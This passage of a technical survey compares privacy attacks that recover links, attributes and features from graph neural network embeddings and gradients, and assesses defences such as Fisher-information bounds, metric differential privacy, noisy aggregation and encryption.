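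Results from separate studies allow only a rough comparison. GLG had an error of about 0.003 on single-node gradients from a two-layer GraphSAGE network. Commey and colleagues' decoder had an R² of 0.32 on embeddings from another two-layer GraphSAGE network, which corresponds to a normalised root error of about 0.82 if the features are centred on zero. As expected, the error was larger for embeddings, but the studies used different data, and GLG attacked an untrained network. With batches of 50 GitHub developers, GLG's error was 1.32, so whether embeddings leak less than gradients depends heavily on how many nodes share a gradient.

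A direct comparison would use one trained network and one set of target nodes. The attacker would receive either the nodes' embeddings or the gradients of batches that contain them, with the same auxiliary data and knowledge of the edges in both cases. Repeating the test with batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 nodes would show roughly at what batch size embeddings become the greater risk. A third attacker should receive both embeddings and gradients, as clients in Guo and colleagues' system do.

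## What leaks even when features cannot be reconstructed

A reconstruction can be wrong about almost every feature and still expose the one that a customer most wants to hide. Suppose accounts have 20 unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and an account's embedding reveals exactly whether the customer has defaulted on a loan but nothing about the other 19. The best possible reconstruction has an R² of only 0.05, which would normally count as a failed attack.

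Training makes such selective leaks likely. A network trained to classify accounts keeps whatever helps to predict the labels and can discard the rest. A network trained to predict links must produce embeddings from which a simple score can separate linked pairs of nodes from unlinked pairs. If a bank has the classifier's weights and receives embeddings from the layer just before the classifier, it can compute whether the model flags another bank's customer as a launderer.

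In June 2026, *Beyond Homophily* gave a lower limit on what such embeddings reveal about links:

$$I(A; H \mid X) \ge I(A; Y \mid X).$$

If the embeddings H retain everything that the edges A add to the features X for predicting the labels Y, they give someone who already knows X at least as much information about A as the labels do. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, which lowers this minimum.

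The limit may also be low. The study estimates that in Cora about 0.28% of paper pairs with the same label have a link, compared with 0.04% of pairs with different labels. Pairs with the same label are therefore about seven times as likely to be linked, but labels alone identify hardly any links with confidence. In practice, embeddings reveal much more about links than labels do.

### Joining nodes with similar embeddings

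In the simplest link attack, the attacker computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and predicts a link wherever the similarity exceeds a threshold. This requires neither the features nor the weights.

Comparing embeddings can reveal links even if the linked nodes' own features are unrelated. Suppose every account has a long vector of random features, so that any two accounts' vectors have a cosine similarity near 0. Accounts p and q deal with each other, and each has two other counterparties, none of them shared. After one layer of averaging, p's and q's embeddings each mix four vectors. Both include the vectors of p and q, so their similarity is about 0.5. Two unlinked accounts with three counterparties each, one of them shared, would have a similarity of about 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 separates the two cases.

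Wu and colleagues tested the attack on eight public graphs, using two-layer GCNs with 128-dimensional embeddings. The table shows the AUC, the percentage chance that a random linked pair is more similar than a random unlinked pair. The first column gives the AUC when similarity is computed from the raw features.

| Dataset | Raw features | Untrained GCN | Trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 46.2 | 87.3 | 79.4 |
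| Chameleon | 55.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 |
| Actor | 44.7 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| Cora | 80.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| CiteSeer | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| PubMed | 87.6 | 99.7 | 89.2 |
| Amazon Products | 52.0 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Reddit | 95.9 | 97.3 | 95.1 |

On Amazon Products, the raw features reveal almost nothing about which nodes are linked, so the leak must come mainly from aggregation, which obscures each node's features but leaves information about its neighbours in the embedding. On Reddit, the trained embeddings reveal no more about links than the features would. Training weakened the attack on every graph, perhaps because it makes the weight matrices stretch some directions much more than others. Adding layers did not reliably protect the links. With five layers instead of two, the attack's AUC on the trained network rose from 94.5 to 98.4 on Amazon Products and from 89.2 to 92.6 on PubMed.

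An attack with a high AUC can still return mostly false links, because almost all pairs in a sparse graph are unlinked. Cora has 5,429 links among about 3.7 million pairs of papers. A threshold that caught every link but also accepted 1% of the unlinked pairs would add about 36,600 false links, nearly seven for each real one.

The attacker also has to choose the threshold. *Finding MNEMON* (2022) describes an attack that chooses it using only the embeddings and a rough idea of where they came from. If they come from a social network, for instance, the attacker samples public social networks to estimate how many neighbours a typical node has, which gives the approximate number of links to look for. The attack then alternates between learning which dimensions of the embeddings to weight most heavily when comparing nodes and using a graph autoencoder to remove doubtful links. It still performed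 well when the estimated number of neighbours was twice the true number.

### When the attack provably succeeds or fails

Wu and colleagues proved that similarity can reveal links in sparse random graphs whose features are unrelated to the edges. They assume a linear network of L layers, and a graph of n nodes in which the expected number of neighbours per node is at most a constant times log n. The weight matrix must not distort directions too much, and the features must be very numerous. With probability at least 1 − 2/n², some threshold then catches every link and has a false alarm rate of at most

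$$\frac{(C \log n)^{2L}}{n},$$

where C is a constant. The rate approaches zero as the graph grows.

The theorem guarantees only that the attacker can find a node's wider surroundings, not that it can pick out the direct neighbours. Each node has nearly n possible false neighbours, so the bound still allows about (C log n)^{2L} false links per node. This is roughly the number of nodes within 2L steps of the target, which are the nodes whose embeddings can depend on some of the same nodes' features as the target's embedding.

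The number of features required is also impractically large. For a two-layer network on a graph the size of Cora, it would have to be much larger than 3 × 10¹³ if C is 1. Wu and colleagues attribute the size of this requirement to their method of proof. In their experiments on random graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, the attack recovered the links almost perfectly with at most 2,048 features, as long as the network had few layers.

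The attack works poorly on dense graphs. Suppose a group has 1,000 accounts and any two of them deal with each other with probability 0.3. Each account then has about 300 counterparties, and any two accounts share about 90. A direct link adds only two shared inputs to their embeddings, the accounts themselves, while the number of shared counterparties typically varies by about nine from pair to pair. Similar embeddings therefore show that two accounts belong to the same group but hardly indicate whether they deal with each other.

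Wu and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error for graphs made up of equal groups. For three groups, with a link probability of 0.3 within groups and 0.05 between them, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to at least 7.5% at any fixed threshold. This limit is modest but does not shrink as the graph grows. In experiments with these settings, the attack fell well short of recovering the links. Group membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the groups are religious communities. Sparse graphs need other protection, such as noisy aggregation, which adds random noise in every layer.

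### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

In some graphs, most links join nodes with different labels. In the Texas web graph, for example, only 13% of links join pages of the same type. *Beyond Homophily* compared the embeddings of a trained two-layer GCN on this graph and got an AUC of 0.35. It got the same AUC on Cornell, a similar web graph.

An AUC below 0.5 means that linked pages tend to be less similar than unlinked ones, so an attacker who knew this could reverse the ranking and score 0.65. The low score is therefore not evidence of privacy, and it may partly reflect how the embeddings were compared. *Beyond Homophily* uses the dot product, which favours long vectors, while Wu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which ignores length. On Cora, the trained GCNs in the two studies gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.98 respectively, although the networks also differed in width.

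The risk also depends on the choice of graph neural network, so a designer cannot judge it from the graph alone. GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, raised the AUC on Texas from 0.35 to 0.76 but lowered it on CiteSeer from 0.76 to 0.51.

*Beyond Homophily* also introduces an attack that doesn't assume linked nodes are similar. The attacker, who has the weights and the true features, guesses the edges, runs the network on the guessed graph, and adjusts the edges so that the resulting embeddings agree more closely with the real ones. The table compares this attack with averaging the similarity scores from the features and the embeddings.

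| Dataset | Averaged similarity | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Texas | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cornell | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Wisconsin | 0.65 | 0.84 |

A variant for graphs whose linked nodes differ adds a term that favours links between nodes with different predicted labels. That term cannot explain the gains in the table, because the attacker did not have the predictions needed to calculate it. When the attacker had them, its scores on the three web graphs were slightly lower. The matching itself helps because the true edges have to reproduce the embeddings whether or not they join similar nodes.

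### Inferring a single attribute

An attacker who wants only one attribute can train a classifier to predict it from the embedding. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar ran an early test of this in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020), trying to infer the location of users of LastFM, a music service, and the gender of Facebook users. The attacker had everyone's embeddings and knew the sensitive attribute for some users. The LastFM network had 7,624 users in 18 locations.

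Duddu and colleagues computed the embeddings with DeepWalk and Node2Vec, which are not GNNs. Both methods take random walks through the network and give similar vectors to users who often appear close together on a walk. With Node2Vec, the best attacks inferred location with an F1 of 0.83 when the attacker had 30% of the data and 0.86 when the attacker had 50%. With DeepWalk, the best F1 at 30% was 0.65. Gender was harder to infer, with a best F1 of 0.61. They give no score for guessing the most common gender or location, so it is unclear how much of the gender result came from the embeddings.

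The random walks use only the links, so the embeddings cannot contain a location that the user entered. They reveal it because people tend to follow others in the same place. This shows that the structure of the network can leak information, but not that an attacker can invert a GNN. Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model prevents an attacker from recovering it by inversion, but the attacker may still infer it from a node's neighbours.

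### Properties of a whole graph

A network that classifies whole graphs pools its node embeddings into a single vector, so even less information might survive. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested what an attacker could learn from such vectors. It used three-layer GraphSAGE networks on collections of proteins and molecules, and each graph's vector contained 192 numbers. The attacker could query the network and had 30% of each collection as auxiliary data.

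For property inference, the attacker trained a classifier to predict which of several ranges a graph's size, density or diameter fell into. With two ranges, it classified the number of nodes correctly for 90.4% of the graphs in DD, a protein dataset, compared with 54.1% for guessing from the average of the auxiliary graphs. The abstract gives the study's best accuracy as 89%. Accuracy fell with more and narrower ranges, so the 90.4% result shows only that the attacker could usually tell larger graphs from smaller ones.

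Plain averaging hid these properties better than two more elaborate pooling methods, and sometimes reduced the attack almost to chance. An average does not show how many nodes went into it, so two separate copies of a molecule, treated as one graph, would have the same pooled vector as a single copy.

But averaging was usually the most vulnerable method in a second attack, which tests whether a graph contains a given subgraph. The attacker subtracts the subgraph's embedding from the whole graph's and gives the difference to a classifier. The best AUC on DD was 0.98, for subgraphs with 80% of the nodes. A high score is expected at that size because the average over most of a graph's nodes is close to the average over all of them. With only 20% of the nodes, the AUC was still 0.86 in one test on enzymes.

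The negative examples in this test were pieces of other graphs in the same collection, so the attacker could succeed by recognising which protein a piece resembled, without checking that every node and edge was present. A company that wants to hide whether its molecule contains a particular structure would need a harder test, with negative examples that differ from the true structure by only a few bonds.

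Zhang and colleagues also generated graphs from the pooled vectors. On one collection of molecules, their structural similarity to the originals was as high as 0.875, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack recovers only edges, and they left recovering edges and node features together to future work. *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* also attacked pooled embeddings, in 2026, and found that a version of its attack with half as many queries could do about as well. Its scores also measure how similar the graphs are, not how accurate the node features are.

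### From recovered links back to features

Recovered links could make feature reconstruction easier, because they give the attacker the aggregation matrix M. For one layer with an invertible φ, the attacker can undo φ to get MXW. If M is also invertible, multiplying by its inverse gives XW, in which each row depends on only one node's features. The attacker still has to undo W to recover X.

This works only if the list of links is accurate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the average Cora paper would have 27 false neighbours and four real ones, so the resulting M would be almost useless. A curious bank has an advantage because it already knows its own customers' transfers and needs only the links between accounts at other banks.

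An attacker can use embeddings to detect some mistakes in a recovered graph. In the earlier chain of three accounts, a–b–c, the averages were 6, 6 and 4. If the attacker wrongly adds a link between a and c, all three averages should be equal. They aren't, so the attacker can reject that graph. But the attacker would not notice a missing link between b and c, because the graph without that link also fits the averages.

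Nodes that share most of their neighbours have the most similar embeddings, which makes their links easier to guess. But aggregation also mixes these nodes' features most thoroughly, which makes the features harder to recover. In the triangle, all three accounts have identical embeddings, so the attacker can easily guess the links but cannot recover the individual features, because M has no inverse.

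Attacks on gradients give some idea of how much knowing the edges helps an attacker. In *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, an attacker with one gradient for a whole graph recovered the node features from GraphSAGE with small errors when it knew the edges, but failed when it did not. The attack failed on a GCN whether or not the attacker knew the edges.

None of the attacks described so far recovers links from embeddings and then uses those links to reconstruct node features from the same embeddings. *Finding MNEMON* recovers only links and states that its attacker cannot infer features because the attacker does not know their format. The matching attack in *Beyond Homophily* needs the true features wherever they exist, so it cannot be a first step towards finding them. PAG, the attack on neighbour generators, works from features to links. GraphDLG comes closest, since it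 predicts edges from a pooled embedding and uses them to solve for features, but from gradients rather than embeddings.

Li and colleagues' graph decoder reconstructs features from smoothed vectors when given the links between nodes. Running it on links recovered by similarity, and comparing its errors with those it makes on the true links, would show whether link recovery and feature reconstruction work together.

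## What added noise and mathematical bounds can guarantee

A lower bound on the reconstruction error covers every method in a stated class, including those not yet invented. A failed attack gives no such guarantee. InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, two schemes for encoding private data before sharing it, resisted their designers' tests, but Carlini and colleagues later broke both. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites such cases and derives a minimum error for any attack on an encoder that adds random noise.

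### How noise limits every attack

Suppose an encoder multiplies an account's value x by a slope s and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who divides the output by s estimates x with an average squared error of σ²/s², so more noise or a shallower slope increases the error. The inverse of this error, s²/σ², is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output's distribution depends on the input.

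For an encoder f with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J replaces the slope. Its entries are the rates at which each output changes with each feature. The log-probability of an embedding e is $-\|e - f(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is $J^\top(e - f(x))/\sigma^2$. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the noise gives the Fisher information matrix

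$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} J^\top J.$$

Maeng and colleagues summarise the matrix by the average of its diagonal entries, which they call dFIL. An attack is unbiased if, for every input, its guesses average out to the truth. By the Cramér-Rao bound, such an attack has an average squared error per feature of at least 1/dFIL. Trained decoders are biased towards typical records, so the bound does not apply to them. For example, an attacker who always guesses the mean has an error equal to the features' variance, no matter how much noise the encoder adds.

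To cover biased attacks too, Maeng and colleagues use the van Trees inequality, which has a short proof for a single feature. Let p(e, x) be the joint density of the embedding and the feature, and let u be the rate at which log p(e, x) changes with x. If the density falls to zero at the ends of its range, integration by parts gives $E[(\hat{x}(e) - x)\,u] = 1$ for any attack x̂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average squared error multiplied by E[u²] is then at least 1. E[u²] is the average Fisher information plus a term Q, which depends only on the distribution of x and is large when x is easy to guess. Therefore

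$$E[(\hat{x} - x)^2] \ge \frac{1}{E[I(x)] + Q}.$$

With several features, dFIL replaces I(x), and the average diagonal entry of a matrix Q replaces the single number.

If x follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, then Q is 1. With a slope of 1, the minimum error is 0.01 for noise of 0.1, 0.5 for noise of 1 and 0.8 for noise of 2. This minimum never exceeds 1, which is the error from guessing the mean.

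Aggregation reduces the encoder's slope. If a layer averages an account with four counterparties whose values the attacker knows, the slope is 1/5, and noise of 1 gives a minimum error of 0.96. But each independent release adds Fisher information. After 100 releases of the same average, each with fresh noise, the minimum error falls to 0.2. A designer therefore has to choose the noise based on all the releases in the training run, including the counterparties' embeddings, which also contain the account's value.

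### What the bound assumes

The bound requires a smooth encoder, so Maeng and colleagues replace ReLU with GELU. It also requires features with a continuous distribution and a smooth density, which rules out binary features. Suppose an encoder sends a binary feature (0 or 1) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The Cramér-Rao formula gives a minimum squared error of 0.01, but an attacker who rounds to whichever of 0 and 1 is closer is wrong only about three times in ten million. The bound therefore offers no guarantee for Cora's binary word features.

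Even for continuous features, the designer has to know Q or estimate it. On artificial Gaussian data, where Maeng and colleagues could calculate Q, the bound held against both attacks they tried. On photographs, they estimated Q with a neural network, after adding noise to the images to make the estimate stable. The estimated bound held with noise of 0.25, but with noise of 0.01 an attack had a lower error than the estimated minimum. The estimate of Q had probably understated what an attacker could guess in advance, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

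The bound is also an average over inputs, so some accounts can be more exposed than it suggests.

How much accuracy is lost depends on where the designer splits the network. The table shows the accuracy of an image classifier with enough noise added to set 1/dFIL to 10. Without noise, the classifier was 92.7% accurate. The adapted version trains with noise, narrows the encoder's output and penalises encoders whose output changes sharply with small changes in the input.

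| Cut | Noise only | Adapted to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Middle | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Late | 78.5% | 92.4% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10.7% is close to chance. GNN systems that share first-layer outputs also split the network early, so this kind of protection may greatly reduce their accuracy, although these tests did not include graphs.

### Bounds for encoders without noise

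As σ approaches zero, the Fisher information grows without limit and the 2023 bound falls to zero. Yet an encoder can hide information without noise. In August 2026, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) addressed this problem in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*. The 2023 bound adds up the information in all directions before inverting the total, so one very exposed direction can hide the fact that the encoder discards another. Their bound inverts the whole matrix first:

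$$\frac{1}{d} E\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\left(E[I(x)] + Q\right)^{-1}\right].$$

Suppose an embedding is the sum of two accounts' values, which are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. With noise of 0.1, the 2023 lower bound on an attacker's error is about 0.01 and the new bound is 0.50. The true minimum error is also 0.50, because even an attacker who knows the sum exactly learns nothing about the difference between the two values.

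Without noise, this formula also breaks down, so Hwang and colleagues derive a separate bound that counts only the directions the encoder ignores. If the columns of U span those directions, the minimum error is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[(U^\top Q U)^{-1}\right].$$

This gives the same error as the even split, k/(k + 1), for a sum of one account's value and those of k unknown neighbours. It gives an average error of 0.2 for the chain of five accounts, where an attacker has every embedding. But this average includes the middle account, whose value the attacker can recover exactly. The other four each have a minimum error of 0.25.

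The noise-free bound is above zero only if the encoder discards the same directions for every input, and the directions ReLU discards usually depend on the input. For example, a layer that applies ReLU to each feature separately sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so no direction is always lost and the bound is zero. The bound can therefore measure what aggregation and a narrow W discard, but it captures very little of what ReLU discards.

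The bound also requires continuous features. The earlier sum, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, does not change along two of the three directions in feature space, so the bound is positive for normally distributed features. If the three features are binary, however, the same sum identifies them exactly.

In tests with linear encoders and Gaussian data, the bounds matched the error of the best possible attack. They also held against the attacks that Hwang and colleagues ran on images, though they were often loose for deep networks. For the noise-free bound, the researchers treated a direction as ignored if its eigenvalue was less than 0.01% of the largest. When they raised the cut-off to 1%, some attacks had less error than the bound. An attacker with precise embeddings can still use weak directions, so a bound calculated this way is not a strict guarantee.

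A reconstruction can also be recognisable when the bound is high. Some handwritten digits remained readable when the bound was within 0.5% of its value for an encoder that reveals nothing. An attacker needs only 3.3 bits of information to know which digit an image shows, and can then output the average image of that digit, which often resembles the original.

### A risk score for gradients and embeddings

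Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, use the Jacobian to estimate how well an attacker could do. They treat a shared gradient or embedding as a function F of the input x and approximate it by a linear map. The best linear inverse recovers the directions that F preserves and sets the rest to zero. If the attacker recovers the k strongest directions, the squared error is at most

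$$\sum_{i > k} (V_i^\top x)^2 + C,$$

where the $V_i$ are the directions in order of strength and C covers the error of the linear approximation. For an embedding that adds the values 10 and 2, the inverse returns 6 and 6, with a total squared error of 32.

This is an upper limit on the best attacker's error, which may be much smaller, so it cannot guarantee privacy. Their definition also lets the best attack use a different inverse for each input. Taken literally, that makes the minimum error zero, because for any input, one possible inverse always outputs that input. Maeng and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over inputs.

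Xu and colleagues turn the formula into a risk score, InvRE, which gives more weight to attacks that are easier to carry out numerically. Images with higher scores tended to have lower reconstruction errors, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.67. The score applies to both gradients and embeddings, but the researchers tested the two on different networks, so their results don't show which leaks more.

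They also use the Jacobian to choose where to add noise. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary embedding noise lowered a classifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 65.0% and raised an attack's squared error from 0.006 to 0.021. Their targeted noise kept accuracy at 68.4% with an error of 0.023. It adds no noise along many of the strongest directions, so an attacker who can estimate those directions can read the embedding along them without noise. The higher error is evidence of protection against one attack, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum error for other attacks.

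### Metric differential privacy

Guo and colleagues add noise to the embeddings in their system, CE-FedGNN, under metric differential privacy. This guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell two inputs apart. A randomised mechanism M satisfies it if, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ordinary differential privacy applies the same ε to every pair of neighbouring inputs. When each embedding is released separately, any two accounts must therefore be hard to tell apart, but a detector needs launderers and ordinary households to have different embeddings. Metric differential privacy instead gives strong protection only between similar inputs.

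CE-FedGNN adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀ to each number in an embedding. The analysis measures the difference between the noisy versions of two embeddings by their Rényi divergence, which is $\alpha\rho^2/2\sigma_0^2$ when the embeddings are a distance ρ apart. The number α controls how much weight rare but revealing outputs receive. Divergences add up over repeated releases, so after R′ releases Guo and colleagues obtain

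$$\varepsilon(\rho) = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left\{\ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta) - \ln\alpha}{\alpha - 1} + \alpha R' \cdot \frac{\rho^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\right\}.$$

Doubling the noise allows four times as many releases with the same guarantee. The attacker knows which accounts' embeddings the clients sent in each round, so the formula doesn't rely on uncertainty about this.

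The researchers set ρ to 0.147, the 90th percentile of the distances between each account and its 50th-nearest neighbour, measured on embeddings of length 1. With this ρ, the stated ε covers at least the 50 nearest neighbours of 90% of the accounts. The table gives ε on HI-Small for δ = 0.0001.

| Account | Distance to 50th neighbour | Noise 0.3 | Noise 1 | Noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.053 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
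| 90th percentile | 0.147 | 51.8 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 99th percentile | 0.279 | 141.0 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Most isolated | 0.891 | 1,059.7 | 131.6 | 12.9 |

In the definition, the exponent is ε multiplied by the distance. These numbers are that whole product at the stated distance, so 10.1 already includes the factor of 0.147.

### What these values permit

An ε of 10.1 allows an output to be about 24,000 times as likely for one account as for another. An attacker who began with two equally likely candidates could become 99.996% sure of the right one. For the most isolated account, the permitted ratio is about 10⁵⁷, which is too large to limit an attacker in practice.

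Those are upper bounds, and most outputs reveal less. The table's values correspond to about 200 releases per account. If two embeddings stay 0.147 apart throughout, an attacker who combines 200 releases with noise of 1 will pick the right account 85% of the time. This success rate is 65% at the median distance and almost 100% for the most isolated account. After a single release, ε at the 90th percentile would be only about 0.5, so most of the weakness comes from repeated releases.

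Sending embeddings less often would strengthen the privacy guarantee. Guo and colleagues report that their detector still outperformed the alternatives when clients communicated every 1,024 steps instead of every 32. A run of 30,000 steps would then have 29 rounds, and by their formula, ε at the 90th percentile would be at most about 3.2 with noise of 1.

Even a small ε leaves some facts unprotected. If an account's 50 nearest neighbours have all defaulted on loans, hiding which of them an embedding belongs to does not hide the default. In a related criticism of metric differential privacy, Hwang and colleagues argue that distances between embeddings often have no clear meaning. In a GNN, an account's features also affect its counterparties' embeddings, but the formula counts only releases of the account's own embedding.

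### The scale of the embeddings

The guarantee's ε values are for embeddings of length 1, but Guo and colleagues allowed lengths of up to 5 in the accuracy tests. Adding noise of 1 to an embedding of length 5 is equivalent to adding noise of only 0.2 to one of length 1.

That is below the lowest noise level in the table. With 200 releases, the formula gives an ε of about 96 at the 90th percentile and about 2,250 for the most isolated account. To get the values in the table's "Noise 1" column, the system would need a noise level of 5. Shorter embeddings lose less protection, but scaling them all to length 1 also removes differences in length that the unscaled embeddings would reveal. Readers therefore cannot pair an accuracy result at a given σ₀ with the ε listed for that σ₀.

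Guo and colleagues plot the accuracy lost to noise but don't list the numbers. They report that moderate noise had little effect, larger noise caused noticeable losses, and the detector stayed competitive with FedAvg, which shares only model weights, even under fairly strong noise. But if noise reduces the detector's accuracy to FedAvg's level, sharing embeddings no longer has any benefit. Their convergence theorem also includes an embedding-noise term proportional to σ₀² that longer training does not remove.

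### Noise inside the aggregation step

A system can also add noise within each GNN layer. Wu and colleagues study noisy aggregation, which scales each neighbour's vector to length 1, multiplies it by W, aggregates the results and adds Gaussian noise. For any attack that infers an edge by comparing embeddings, they prove that the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to at least

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{C}{\sigma^2}\sum_l \|W_l\|^2\right)}.$$

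Here $\|W_l\|$ is the most that layer l's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and C is 1 for GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE with averaging. With two layers of norm 1, noise of 1 gives a minimum of 7% and noise of 4 gives 66%. If training doubles the norms, the minimum at noise of 1 drops to about 0.02%.

In experiments on Cora, Wu and colleagues left the weights unconstrained and used more than 1,024 dimensions. Some of these networks had accuracy above 70% while the link attack's AUC was below 60, where 50 is chance. But unconstrained weights can grow until the formula guarantees almost nothing, so the low AUC shows only that this attack failed. When they held the weight norms near 1 and used noise of 0.01 or 0.05, the attack still had some success, especially with few dimensions. The theorem protects individual edges and sets no minimum error for reconstructing node features.

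### Encryption

Encryption hides embeddings, like FedGCN's sums, from eavesdroppers and the server, but not from the bank that decrypts them. Unlike noise, it leaves the values accurate, so any attack that works on noise-free embeddings also works on decrypted ones.

Secure aggregation limits what the recipient learns by revealing only a total. Guo and colleagues suggest that it could also strengthen their guarantee by hiding which accounts contributed to a round. But their GNN needs a separate embedding for each foreign counterparty, so the clients cannot simply replace these vectors with one total. Computing on encrypted embeddings throughout would avoid giving the bank readable vectors, but Xu and colleagues left encryption out of their comparison of defences because of its communication and computing overhead.
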